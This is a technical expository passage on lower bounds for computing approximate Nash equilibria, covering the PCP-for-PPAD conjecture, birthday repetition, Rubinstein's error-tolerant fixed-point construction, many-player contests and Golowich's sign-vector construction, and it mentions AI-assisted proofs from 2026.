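Lower bounds on queries or communication cannot separate polynomial from quasi-polynomial time in two-player games. The two payoff tables have only 2n² entries, so an algorithm can read them all, or the players can send them all to each other, in polynomial time. These models don't count the computation that remains after that.

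Some lower bounds do reach quasi-polynomial time, but they apply only to restricted kinds of algorithms. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved that every oblivious algorithm needs $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ steps for small constant errors. An oblivious algorithm chooses its candidate strategies without looking at the payoffs and uses the payoffs only to check them. The search over short lists is oblivious, but the descent method of Tsaknakis and Spirakis is not, since it computes its strategies from the payoffs.

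Pravesh Kothari and Ruta Mehta extended the limit in 2018 to algorithms based on sum-of-squares, a family of convex programs that use polynomials of degree up to d. A larger d makes the program more powerful, but solving it takes about $n^{O(d)}$ steps. Their result covers algorithms that solve such a program, turn its solution into a list of candidate strategies and check the list. For some constant error, no such algorithm succeeds if d grows more slowly than log n and the list has $n^{o(\log n)}$ candidates. This is stronger evidence than the oblivious bound, because sum-of-squares captures many of the best approximation algorithms for other problems.

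### Equilibria in which a few players may fail

ETH for PPAD is an assumption about solving End-of-the-Line exactly. The reductions to two-player games also need an intermediate problem that stays hard even if a small part of the solution is allowed to be wrong, because a player with small regret can still put a small share of their probability on bad strategies.

Babichenko and colleagues use a polymatrix game, in which many players are placed on a graph. Each player plays a two-player game with each neighbor but must use the same strategy in all of them, and the player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from these games. In an (ε, δ)-weak approximate equilibrium, at most a fraction δ of the players have a regret above ε. With 1,000 players and δ = 0.01, up to ten players may have a regret above ε.

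The generalized circuits from the earlier proofs become easy to solve if a solver may ignore a few gates. In the circuit that Chen and colleagues built, every loop passes through the gates that copy the result back into the coordinates. In 367 dimensions, there are 367 such gates among billions. A solver could pick any starting point, ignore those 367 gates and evaluate all the others in order. A hard instance must therefore still have loops after any small fraction of its gates is removed.

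### The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture

In this problem, the nodes of a generalized circuit hold values between 0 and 1, so a constant error makes sense. Rubinstein had already proved that finding an ε-approximate solution is PPAD-complete for some constant ε if every gate must be satisfied. Babichenko and colleagues conjectured a version of this result in which some gates may be left unsatisfied.

The **PCP-for-PPAD conjecture** is that, for some constants ε, δ > 0, there is a quasilinear reduction from End-of-the-Line to the problem of finding values for a generalized circuit that satisfy at least a 1 − δ fraction of its gates to within error ε.

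A quasilinear reduction turns an instance of size m into a circuit of size m times a polylogarithmic factor. Together with ETH for PPAD, the conjecture implies that the circuit problem takes time nearly exponential in the circuit's size. A reduction that squared the size would still prove PPAD-hardness, but it would give a weaker lower bound. A circuit of size M would come from an instance of size √M, so the bound would be about $2^{\sqrt M}$, as in the third row of the table above.

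The name comes from the PCP theorem for NP, where PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof". According to that theorem, every true statement in NP has a proof that someone can check by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits. Equivalently, it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a constant fraction of the clauses.

For generalized circuits, the proof is the list of node values. Each value needs a constant number of bits because a constant error is allowed. Each gate involves at most three values. If more than 1% of the gates are wrong, checking 300 random gates finds a wrong one with probability at least 95%, however large the circuit is.

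The analogy is limited because a formula can be unsatisfiable, while a generalized circuit always has an approximate solution. The PCP theorem shows that it is hard to decide whether a good solution exists. In PPAD a solution always exists, and the conjecture is that finding even a mostly correct one is hard.

### From circuits to games with three neighbors

Babichenko and colleagues show that the circuit problem is equivalent, up to the constants, to finding a weak approximate equilibrium of a polymatrix game in which each player has two actions and three neighbors. The main difficulty in the proof is handling nodes whose values are inputs to many gates. They issued a corrected full version of the paper on 5 September 2025.

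The tree of copies from the earlier proofs fails at a constant error. A value with a million readers needs about 20 levels, and if each copy adds an error of 0.1, the total error can reach 2, which is more than the whole range of values. The proof avoids this by copying only true or false values, which logic gates restore at every step:

1. Compare the value with 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. A value of 0.73 gives seven trues, followed by falses.
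2. Copy each of these bits through a tree of NOT gates with an even number of levels, so that the negations cancel.
3. At each reader, add up the bits, with a weight of 0.1 each. This gives 0.7, which is within 0.1 of the original value.

Each gate then becomes a gadget with a constant number of players. If only a small fraction of the players have large regret, only a small fraction of the gadgets fail. Finally, the usual conversion from well-supported equilibria squares the constant error. In the other direction, a constant number of gates can compute each player's approximate best response, so a solution of the circuit also gives an equilibrium of the game.

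*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* starts from a single assumption that combines this conjecture with ETH for PPAD. The assumption is that, for some constants ε and δ, finding a weak approximate equilibrium takes $2^{\tilde\Omega(m)}$ steps in certain polymatrix games. These games have two sides of m players each, and each player has two actions and interacts with at most three players, all on the other side.

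Proving hardness for some problems outside game theory also requires the conjecture. In a Fisher market, buyers with fixed budgets compete for goods in fixed supply, and an equilibrium is a set of prices at which the buyers' best purchases use up the supply. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) considers markets in which each buyer wants only a bounded number of goods and each good has a bounded number of interested buyers. For these markets, it proves that a version of the problem with constant error is PPAD-hard if and only if the circuit problem with exceptions is. Proving the market problem hard would therefore also prove the conjecture, at least in the form that doesn't require a quasilinear reduction.

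### The proof of the conjecture

OpenAI released a proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture in a manuscript dated 25 September 2026. The proof gives the quasilinear reduction that Babichenko and colleagues had asked for. The manuscript is in a public collection. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI put 722 manuscripts there on the night of 6 October, and that they solve 372 open problems in mathematics and computer science.

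With this proof, lower bounds that assumed both the conjecture and ETH for PPAD now depend only on ETH for PPAD. Results that assumed the conjecture alone now depend only on the hardness of PPAD. Babichenko and colleagues' result on relative error is one of these, so the relative-error problem that constrains only each player's average payoff is PPAD-complete for some constant ε.

Another result concerns the Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism, which allocates items such as dormitory rooms by giving people artificial money to buy chances of getting each item. In *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models*, Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026) show that if the conjecture holds, computing an equilibrium with a small constant error is PPAD-hard even when everyone values each item at 0, 1/2 or 1. They mention OpenAI's proof but still state their theorem as conditional on the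 conjecture.

The proof shows that if End-of-the-Line takes nearly exponential time, so does the version with exceptions, but it doesn't make ETH for PPAD any more or less likely.

### The refutation of the ordinary hypothesis

ETH for PPAD is named after the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. They conjectured that 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas with at most three variables per clause, takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas with n variables, for some constant c > 0.

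On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted this. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, describes the algorithm. It counts all satisfying assignments of a formula whose clauses have a fixed maximum length, without using randomness and with only a polynomial amount of memory. Its running time is

$$2^{O\left(n \,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

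A proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, proves a slightly weaker bound with $(\log\log n)^2$ in place of $\log\log n$. Both bounds eventually fall below $2^{cn}$ for every $c > 0$, so both refute the hypothesis. Deng and colleagues also cite a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT by Anthropic's model Claude.

The improvement over exponential time is tiny. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O, the exponent in the formula above stays below n only once n passes 65,536. For the bound verified in Lean, n must exceed $2^{65{,}536}$. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, expects no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers people use in practice.

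The algorithm also speeds up End-of-the-Line slightly, because we can write an instance as a 3-SAT formula:

1. Take one variable for each bit of an unknown vertex x and one for each gate in the calculation of S(x), P(S(x)), P(x) and S(P(x)).
2. Add clauses that force each gate variable to have the correct value, and clauses that require x to be an end of a path other than the given one. This takes only a constant times m variables.
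3. Fix the bits of x one at a time, and use the counting algorithm after each choice to make sure that a solution remains.

End-of-the-Line therefore takes at most about $2^{m/\sqrt{\log m}}$ steps, ignoring the log log factor. This doesn't refute ETH for PPAD, which allows the exponent to be smaller than m by any fixed power of log m, but it would refute a version that required $2^{cm}$ steps. Deng and colleagues make the same point in defending their use of the hypothesis.

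By the same encoding, an algorithm that solved 3-SAT in $2^{n^{0.99}}$ steps would refute ETH for PPAD, although weaker lower bounds at constant error could survive. An algorithm that took $2^{n^{0.49}}$ steps would solve End-of-the-Line in fewer than $2^{\sqrt m}$ steps, and reductions of the present size would then give no lower bound.

The evidence for the ordinary hypothesis was much like the evidence for ETH for PPAD. Query algorithms needed exponential time, and nobody had found a subexponential algorithm despite decades of trying. The refutation is a reason to trust such evidence less about the precise exponent, but the algorithm behind it saves so little that it is weak evidence that much larger savings are possible.

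### Approximate equilibria with near-best total payoff

Some lower bounds for games relied on the ordinary hypothesis. The most important of these concern finding an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the best possible. The exhaustive search over short lists finds one in quasi-polynomial time, and these bounds address whether a polynomial-time algorithm could.

Elad Hazan and Robert Krauthgamer gave the first evidence against this by showing that such an algorithm could find a group of mutually connected vertices planted in a random graph, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. In 2015, Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein proved that for some constant error the task takes $n^{\tilde\Omega(\log n)}$ steps if the exponential time hypothesis is true. Argyrios Deligkas, John Fearnley and Rahul Savani extended this to every constant error below 1/8.

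Satisfiability is a suitable starting point here because a game may have no equilibrium with a high total payoff. A reduction can turn a satisfiable formula into a game that has such an equilibrium, and an unsatisfiable formula into a game where all equilibria, even approximate ones, have a clearly lower total payoff.

Lower bounds for finding any approximate equilibrium start from End-of-the-Line because a suitable reduction from satisfiability probably doesn't exist. By the argument of Megiddo and Papadimitriou, a reduction from a formula with $n$ variables to a game with $2^{\sqrt n}$ actions would give every unsatisfiable formula a proof of length about $2^{O(\sqrt n)}$, and few researchers expect such short proofs to exist.

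Now that the exponential time hypothesis is false, the theorems about total payoff have no force as stated. A slightly weaker hypothesis rescues them: 3-SAT takes at least $2^{n/(\log n)^c}$ steps for some constant c. The reduction turns a formula with n variables into a game with N actions, where log N is √n up to polylogarithmic factors. Under the weaker hypothesis, solving the game takes

$$2^{n/(\log n)^c} = N^{\tilde\Omega(\log N)}$$

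steps, which is the same bound as before. The tilde already hid factors of this size, because the reduction uses a PCP construction that makes the formula longer by a polylogarithmic factor. OpenAI's algorithm only forces c to be at least about 1/2.

ETH for PPAD implies this weaker hypothesis. End-of-the-Line can be encoded as a formula, so a 3-SAT algorithm faster than the weaker hypothesis allows would also refute ETH for PPAD.

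## Hardness at a small constant error

Aviad Rubinstein proved in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* that if ETH for PPAD is true, no algorithm for small constant errors can be much faster than the exhaustive search over short lists.

**Theorem.** There is a constant ε > 0 such that, if ETH for PPAD is true, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with n actions per player takes time $n^{(\log n)^{1-o(1)}}$.

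The o(1) term tends to zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually exceeds $(\log n)^{0.99}$, or log n raised to any other fixed power below 1. The search has an exponent of order log n, so it can be improved only slightly. The theorem also rules out a PTAS, which Chen and colleagues had conjectured to exist.

Babichenko and colleagues had already found a short argument for such a bound, but it relied on the then-unproved PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. Their argument shows where the log n in the exponent comes from, and Rubinstein's proof reuses its last step.

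### Packing many players into one action

The argument starts from a polymatrix game with two sides of m players each, which we call nodes to distinguish them from the two players of the final game. Each node has two actions and interacts with three nodes on the other side. Suppose that finding a weak approximate equilibrium, in which a small fraction of the nodes may have large regret, takes about $2^m$ steps.

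In the two-player game, the row player controls the nodes on one side and the column player controls those on the other. Each side is divided into blocks. A player's action is to choose one block from their side and an action for every node in it. Each player earns what the nodes in their chosen block would earn from interacting with the other player's chosen block.

The size of the blocks matters a great deal. With m = 10,000 there are 30,000 interactions between the two sides, and the possibilities are:

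| Nodes per block | Blocks per side | Average interactions between two blocks | Actions per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0003 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.03 | $10^6$ |
| 100 | 100 | 3 | $10^{32}$ |
| 1,000 | 10 | 300 | $10^{302}$ |
| 10,000 | 1 | 30,000 | $10^{3010}$ |

If each block has one node, the two players almost never pick nodes that interact, which makes expected payoffs so small that any behaviour keeps regret below any fixed constant. If all the nodes on each side form one block, writing down the game takes as long as solving the polymatrix game by brute force. With 10,000 nodes, the smallest blocks that regularly interact have about 100 nodes, the square root of that number.

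This technique is called birthday repetition, after the fact that a group of only 23 people, which contains 253 pairs, has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. Similarly, two blocks of 100 nodes form 10,000 pairs with one node from each block, and each pair interacts with probability 3/10,000.

The payoffs have to fit a fixed range, so no pair of blocks can have hundreds of interactions, even though the average is three. Babichenko and colleagues arbitrarily divide one side into blocks of 100 and place the nodes of the other side one at a time. A new node may not go into a block that already has 200 nodes, or into one that already has 18 interactions with the block of one of its neighbours. Fewer than half of the 100 blocks can be full, because they hold fewer than 100 nodes on average. Each of the node's three neighbours rules out fewer than a sixth of the blocks, because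 18 is six times the average number of interactions. So there is always a block left for the new node.

The number of actions n is about $2^{\sqrt m}$, up to polylogarithmic factors in the exponent, so $2^m$ is about $n^{\log n}$. An algorithm that solved the two-player game in far fewer than $n^{\log n}$ steps would solve the polymatrix game in far fewer than $2^m$ steps.

### A hiding game that spreads the players out

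So far nothing makes the players use all of their blocks. They could settle on one block each, play well in the three or so interactions between those two blocks, and leave the other 9,900 nodes on each side undetermined.

To prevent this, the players also play two rounds of Althöfer's hiding game from earlier, in which the searcher covers half of the places. In one round, the row player's block is its hiding place, and the column player searches 50 of the row player's 100 blocks. The other round swaps the roles, and the winner of each round earns 1. Babichenko and colleagues scale the payoffs of the main game down to at most a small constant λ, so that hiding well matters more.

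Suppose that λ = 0.01 and that both players have a regret of at most 0.001. Then the row player can't put more than 0.53 of its probability on any 50 blocks:

1. If it did, the column player could search those 50 blocks and win with probability above 0.53. Its regret is at most 0.001, so it must already win with probability at least 0.529.
2. The row player therefore escapes with probability at most 0.471. The main game adds at most 0.01, for a total of 0.481.
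3. By choosing its block evenly at random, the row player would escape with probability 0.5 whatever the column player did. Its regret is therefore at least 0.019, which contradicts the assumption.

So moving at most 0.06 of the row player's probability would make the distribution over blocks exactly even. The same bound would hold with a million blocks, which is why this game works at a constant error. Roughgarden notes that simple generalizations of rock-paper-scissors lack this property. In a version of matching pennies where the column player has to name the exact block, a row player who used only half of the 100 blocks would raise the column player's chance of winning from 1% to 2%. Allowing a constant regret of 0.02 would not rule this out. Chen and colleagues compensated with payoffs of ±2K³, but at a constant error the gates' payoffs would be too small by comparison to matter.

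The searcher picks 50 of the 100 blocks, which multiplies the number of actions by about $10^{29}$. Each player then has $n \approx 10^{61} \approx 2^{203}$ actions, so $2^{10{,}000}$ steps are about $n^{49}$. Without blocks, the hiding game would be far too large, since a searcher who picked half of 10,000 individual nodes would have nearly $2^{10{,}000}$ choices.

### What a small regret guarantees

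We can extract a strategy for each node from an approximate equilibrium of the two-player game. The strategy is the probability that the controlling player gives the node its first action, conditional on choosing the node's block. The row player picks this action without knowing which block the column player will choose, so the action has to suit all three of the node's neighbours at once, as in the polymatrix game.

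Now suppose that some node could gain 0.3 by switching actions. The row player chooses the node's block about one time in 100, and the column player chooses the block of a given neighbour about one time in 100, so each interaction counts about one time in 10,000. Correcting the node would raise the row player's payoff in the main game by only about 0.00003, even before scaling by λ. But the row player can correct all of its nodes at once. If 1,000 of them could gain 0.3 each, the total gain would be about 0.03 before scaling.

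A small constant regret therefore limits the number of badly playing nodes but barely constrains any particular node. In the reduction, if a weak approximate equilibrium with node regret ε and a fraction δ of exceptions is hard to find, then so is a two-player equilibrium with regret of order εδλ. The spreading is imperfect and may be badly off for up to a fraction √λ of the blocks. This fraction must be smaller than δ, so λ is of order δ², and the regret is of order εδ³. With ε = δ = 0.01, that is about $10^{-8}$ before further constant factors.

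### Why hardness for every player is not enough

In 2015 Rubinstein proved that, for some constant ε, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete in polymatrix games where each player has two actions and three neighbours. This doesn't conflict with the quasi-polynomial search, which runs in quasi-polynomial time only when there are few players. With 10,000 players, a search that tries only multiples of 0.1 for each player's probability of choosing the first action would still have to check $11^{10{,}000}$ profiles.

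This theorem requires every player to have small regret, and the reduction to two players can't enforce that. An algorithm for the two-player game could return a profile in which a few nodes play badly, which may be enough to make the profile useless. As with the circuits from the earlier proofs, ignoring a few constraints can break every loop, and the remaining constraints are then easy to satisfy. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* gives this as the reason birthday repetition could not be applied directly. PPAD had no equivalent of the PCP theorem at the time.

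OpenAI's proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture has since filled this gap. Birthday repetition now gives the lower bound assuming only ETH for PPAD, with an exponent of log n divided by a power of log log n, which is slightly better than Rubinstein's. Without this result in 2016, Rubinstein instead used a fixed-point problem that already tolerates errors.

### A fixed-point problem that tolerates errors

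Let f be a continuous function from a d-dimensional cube to itself, where d is proportional to the size m of the End-of-the-Line instance. Rubinstein's earlier theorem relied on the hardness of finding a point x where f(x) is close to x in every coordinate. The new proof needs the problem to remain hard even when f(x) only has to be close to x on average, as measured by the square root of the mean squared difference over the coordinates.

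Earlier constructions fail this test. They draw the paths of End-of-the-Line between neighbouring grid points, which differ in one coordinate, and f moves points along these paths. If f moves a point by 0.1 in one of 10,000 coordinates, the root-mean-square distance is 0.001, so every point on the path counts as an approximate fixed point. If f instead moves a point by 0.1 in a quarter of the coordinates, the distance is 0.05.

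Rubinstein therefore writes the vertices in an error-correcting code, which turns bit strings into longer ones in such a way that any two different strings end up far apart. A simple example takes three bits a, b and c and lists a, b, c, a+b, a+c, b+c and a+b+c, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. It encodes 101 as 1011010 and 011 as 0111100, which differ in four of the seven positions. The same is true of any other two encodings. (This code becomes exponentially long for longer strings. The proof uses one whose length is only a constant times that of the original.)

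In the eight-vertex graph from earlier, 101 leads to 011. The new path gets from one to the other in four straight lines:

| Current vertex | Next vertex | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1011010 | 1011010 | 0000000 |
| 1011010 | 0111100 | 0000000 |
| 1011010 | 0111100 | 1111111 |
| 0111100 | 0111100 | 1111111 |
| 0111100 | 0111100 | 0000000 |

Each line changes only one of the three parts. Given a point near a line, a circuit can decode the other two parts, even if some of their coordinates are wrong, and then use S and P to find where the line goes. Since every line changes a constant fraction of the coordinates, f can push points along the line by a constant average distance.

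Most points in the cube are far from every line, and many are far from any encoding. In a PCP for an NP problem, the verifier would reject such a string. Rejection has no obvious meaning for a PPAD problem, which always has a solution. Rubinstein's function handles these points with an extra group of coordinates, along which it pushes them all in the same default direction. They are therefore never fixed points, and the function does not need to decode them.

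### Local checks on blocks of coordinates

Turning f directly into a two-player game gives the players too many actions. In this game, the row player picks a point x and tries to match the column player's point y, while the column player tries to match f(x), so both succeed only when x = y = f(x). With 10,000 coordinates, each a multiple of 0.1, each player would have $11^{10{,}000}$ actions. For the game to be the right size, each action can describe only about 100 coordinates.

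Roughgarden explains the idea with functions in which each coordinate of f(x) depends only on the same coordinate of x. The 10,000 coordinates form a 100 by 100 grid. The row player picks a row and fills in its 100 values, the column player does the same with a column, and their payoffs depend on the one cell they share. The hiding game makes them spread their choices evenly over rows and columns. In every approximate equilibrium, the row player's strategy then describes a point that f moves very little on average.

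Such functions are easy, however, because bisection finds a fixed point in each coordinate separately. In the hard function, computing one coordinate of f(x) requires knowing the current vertex and the next one, and every vertex is spread over thousands of coordinates. Rubinstein reduces the number of coordinates needed to about √m in three steps.

First, the proof splits each step of the path into many smaller steps. Each vertex of a new graph records a partly finished calculation of S, and each step along the new path carries out one more gate. A step therefore changes only a constant number of bits, and a counter stored with each record shows which bits come next.

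Second, the code is linear, so encoding the sum of two strings gives the sum of their encodings. In the example, moving from 101 to 011 means adding 110, whose encoding is 1100110. Adding this to 1011010 gives 0111100, the encoding of 011. Each position of the next vertex's encoding therefore depends only on the counter, the few bits that change, and the same position of the current encoding.

The third step deals with strings that are not valid records of any calculation and so are not vertices. The function f has to treat them differently, but checking a record directly means reading all of it. Rubinstein attaches a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) that the record is valid, so that a verifier can check it by reading about √m positions. The proof for the next record must also be easy to compute from a small part of that record's encoding. Standard PCPs don't allow this, because one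 position of the proof can depend on the entire record. Rubinstein's proof arranges the conditions to check in a grid of about √m by √m. Each position of the proof depends only on a single row of the grid, and the verifier combines the rows itself.

The result is a polymatrix game with about √m players on each side. Each player on the first side represents one random choice the verifier could make and fills in the positions the verifier would read. Each player on the second side fills in a block of about √m coordinates and uses the first side's answers to compute f there. This is why the verifier may use only half as many random bits as it takes to pick one position out of m. With the usual number, the first side would have at least m players, and the hiding game would again have about $2^m$ actions.

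If all but a small fraction of the players have small regret, the points that the two sides describe are close on average to each other and to f's output. The few players with large regret corrupt only a few coordinates, which the code can correct. The reduction to two players is the same as before, with each of the two choosing one player of the polymatrix game and an action for it. The players don't need to be grouped into blocks, because each already holds a block's worth of information. The two-player game has $2^{m^{1/2+o(1)}}$ actions per player, and the o(1) in this exponent gives the o(1) in the theorem.

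### The size of the constant

The theorem establishes hardness for some constant ε, but no usable value is known. The proof depends on a sequence of seven constants, each of which must be smaller than any polynomial in the next. If each constant were only the tenth power of the next and the largest were 0.1, the sixth largest, which bounds the regret in the polymatrix game, would be $10^{-100{,}000}$. The reduction to two players squares this number and multiplies the result by the square of another small number.

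Rubinstein did not try to make the constant large, and any positive constant is enough to rule out a PTAS. But the theorem does not show whether the problem is hard for errors such as 0.1 or 0.01. Babichenko and colleagues' approach has the same limitation, because its constant depends on the ε and δ in the PCP-for-PPAD theorem.

### Larger errors with more players

In October 2026 Xiaotie Deng, Ningyuan Li, Zihe Wang and Jie Zhang extended the hardness to every error below 1, but for games with more players. Their result answers the question of whether some fixed error below 1 is achievable in polynomial time for every fixed number of players. Assuming ETH for PPAD, no such error exists. Two of OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, helped them find and simplify the proof.

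Their reduction takes a two-player game that is hard at a small error and builds a contest for a constant number of players, C. Each contestant submits a list of t pairs, where a pair is one row and one column of the original game. All lists start with equal weight, and the rules then process the lists in t rounds. In each round:

1. The pairs in that round's position on the lists, counted by weight, give a distribution over rows and a distribution over columns.
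2. Each pair gets a score, the average of what its row earns against the column distribution and what its column earns against the row distribution.
3. The rules cut the weight of the lowest-scoring lists until the total weight has fallen by a fixed percentage.

A contestant earns 1 if its list still has its full weight at the end, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original game is matching pennies, and in some round the pairs amount to both players choosing heads with probability 0.6. The matcher earns 0.6 from heads and the mismatcher earns 0.6 from tails, so (heads, tails) scores 0.6. (Tails, heads) scores 0.4, and the other two pairs score 0.5. The cuts fall on (tails, heads) first, and a contestant who submitted (heads, tails) is safe. If both distributions were even, all four pairs would score 0.5, so every list would lose some weight and nobody could have avoided this by choosing a different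 pair.

One way to amplify an error of 0.1 in the original game to 0.9 in the contest is to cut 2.5% of the remaining weight in each of 119 rounds. The total weight at the end is then 0.975¹¹⁹, or about 0.049, so the contestants earn at most about 0.049 on average, whatever they do.

Suppose that in every round more than 5% of the weight is on pairs that score at least 0.02 below the best pair. The cut of 2.5% can come entirely from these, so the best pair is not cut. A contestant who submitted the best pair for every round would almost certainly earn 1, provided C is large enough that the lists drawn resemble the average of the contestants' strategies. Everyone could therefore gain about 0.95 on average, which is impossible in a 0.9-approximate equilibrium.

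So in any such equilibrium, at least 95% of the weight in some round is on pairs that score within 0.02 of the best. The row and column distributions from that round have regret of at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.09 in the original game. An algorithm can find the round by running the same cuts on the average of the contestants' strategies.

t and C depend on the two errors and not on n, so the contest's payoff table is only polynomially larger than the original game's, and the quasi-polynomial lower bound carries over. But the polynomial is enormous. Each contestant has $n^{238}$ possible lists, and with these settings the formulas in the proof require a number of contestants that is hundreds of digits long. The result also holds if any fixed fraction less than 1 of the contestants may have large regret, and all payoffs are 0 or 1.

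### Why two players cannot be this hard

The same theorem can't hold for two players. The three-step algorithm reaches a regret of 1/2 in polynomial time and newer ones reach about 0.31, so finding a 0.4-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game doesn't require quasi-polynomial time.

Similar limits apply to any fixed number of players. Applying the earlier 1/(2 − α) rule once for each added player raises the guaranteed error from 1/2 for two players to 2/3 for three, 3/4 for four, and 1 − 1/p for p players. A polynomial-time algorithm can therefore always achieve an error of 0.9 with ten players, so hardness at 0.9 requires at least 11. The number of players needed for hardness grows without limit as the error approaches 1.

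The contest breaks down with few contestants because each one's list then has a large effect on the scores. With thousands of contestants, one that changes its list hardly affects the scores, so the best pair stays the best. With two, each list is half of the total weight, so switching to the pair that used to score highest changes the scores.

At an error of 0.9, the problem becomes hard at some number of players between 11 and a number with hundreds of digits. As the error ε approaches 1, the number of players needed in the reduction by Deng and colleagues grows faster than any fixed power of 1/(1 − ε), while the simple algorithm implies only that hardness requires more than 1/(1 − ε) players. They leave open whether a number of players polynomial in 1/(1 − ε), or even proportional to it, would be enough for hardness.

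## Hardness when the error shrinks as the game grows

For a small constant error, the best possible exponent is now known to be about log n. When ε shrinks as the game grows, the exponent of the sampling search is (log n)/ε², and the factor 1/ε² soon matters more than log n. With a million actions, log n is about 20, while 1/ε² at ε = 0.01 is 10,000. The lower bounds known before 2026 had only 1/ε in place of 1/ε². Noah Golowich closed this gap in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (10 September 2026).

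**Theorem.** Let ε(n) tend to zero, but more slowly than 1/√n. Under ETH for PPAD and the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, no algorithm finds ε(n)-approximate equilibria of two-player games with n actions per player in time
$$n^{\left((\log n)/\varepsilon(n)^2\right)^{1-c}}$$
for any constant c > 0.

The function ε(n) must also be easy to compute and must not drop suddenly. At ε = 1/log n, for example, the search's running time has an exponent of order (log n)³, and the theorem rules out an exponent of (log n)^2.99.

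OpenAI's proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is dated fifteen days after Golowich's paper. In October, Deng and colleagues still described the theorem as depending on both this conjecture and ETH for PPAD, though they also cited OpenAI's proof. With that proof, the theorem depends only on ETH for PPAD.

### Why equal blocks fall short

In ordinary birthday repetition, each block holds about √m of the m nodes on its side of the polymatrix game when the error is constant. A smaller error allows smaller blocks of k nodes, but the saving is limited:

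1. Two random blocks share about k²/m interactions, ignoring constants. Whatever a player could gain by correcting all its nodes shrinks by the same factor.
2. A regret of ε can therefore only expose bad play if k²/m is at least about ε, so k must be about √(εm).
3. Naming an action takes about k bits, so log n is about √(εm) and m is about (log n)²/ε.
4. The assumed time of $2^m$ steps for the polymatrix game is then about $n^{(\log n)/\varepsilon}$.

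To get 1/ε² in the exponent, the same m has to fit into a game with fewer actions, without shrinking the payoffs any further.

### Writing strategies as signs

Golowich first replaces each node's probability p of playing its first action with x = 2p − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. If the first action's payoff is d higher than the second's, changing x to x′ raises the node's expected payoff by ½(x′ − x)d.

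Suppose both players in matching pennies choose heads with probability 0.6, so both numbers are 0.2. Heads pays the matcher 0.2 more than tails, so the matcher gains ½ × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08 by moving to x′ = 1. Heads pays the mismatcher 0.2 less than tails, so the mismatcher gains ½ × 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.12 by moving to −1. These are the regrets calculated earlier.

Solving the polymatrix game becomes finding two vectors x and y, each with m entries between −1 and 1. The advantage of left node i's first action is a fixed number $a_i$ plus the sum of $A_{ij}y_j$ over its neighbours j, and a matrix B and vector b define the advantages for the right nodes in the same way. The error of a solution is the most each node can gain by changing its strategy, averaged over the nodes on a side. If that average is at most εδ, at most a fraction δ of those nodes can gain more than ε, so a solution with a small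 constant error gives a weak approximate equilibrium.

### A few long blocks against many short ones

In the new construction, the row player has t blocks of about h nodes each and the column player has h blocks of about t nodes each, where t is much smaller than h and th is about m. There are about m pairs of blocks and at most 3m interactions, so a pair shares at most about three interactions on average, as it does when both blocks have size √m.

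No pair of blocks may share many more interactions than that, because the payoffs must stay bounded. Golowich divides the left nodes into blocks arbitrarily, then colours the right nodes so that any two with neighbours in the same left block get different colours. A theorem on balanced colourings makes the colour classes nearly equal in size. If every node has three neighbours, each right block is a union of 24 colour classes. Each class contains at most one node with neighbours in a given left block, so a left block and a right block share at most 24 × 3 = 72 interactions.

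A column action names a block and a sign, +1 or −1, for each of its t nodes, which takes about t bits plus the name of the block. If the row player did the same, it would need $2^h$ actions per block, far more than before. Instead, the row player chooses from a small set V of sign vectors. When the row player picks block I and vector v, and the column player picks block J and signs z, the row player earns an amount proportional to

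$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i\in I} a_i v_i \;+\; \sum_{i\in I,\; j\in J} A_{ij}\, v_i z_j .$$

The factor 1/h appears because each interaction counts only when the column player picks the right one of its h blocks, while the first sum always counts.

### A small set of sign vectors

With all $2^h$ sign vectors available, mixtures can produce any list of h averages between −1 and 1. With far fewer vectors, mixtures can still produce every list whose entries are small enough. The simplest case uses a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions:

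| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Second row | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Third row | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Fourth row | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The four rows and their negatives make 8 of the 16 possible vectors. Playing the first three rows and the negative of the fourth with probability ¼ each gives exactly the averages (½, ½, ½, −½). Any other four averages between −½ and ½ can also be matched exactly by some mix of the 8 vectors.

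For length h, the 2h vectors cover the cube whose coordinates range from −1/√h to 1/√h. The proof starts by writing a target vector inside this cube as a weighted sum of the rows.

- The rows are perpendicular and have length √h, and the target has length at most 1, so the squares of the weights add up to at most 1/h.
- There are h weights, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their absolute values add up to at most 1.
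- A negative weight means using the negative of the row. If the total is below 1, the player can spend the remainder equally on a row and its negative, which cancel.

More vectors cover a larger cube. Golowich splits the h positions into t groups and builds each vector from a pattern of pseudorandom signs, flipping each group's signs as a whole or leaving them alone. There are $h^4$ patterns and $2^t$ ways to flip the groups, so V has $h^4 2^t$ vectors, and its mixtures cover a cube shrunk by

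$$\rho = \frac14\sqrt{\frac{t}{h}}.$$

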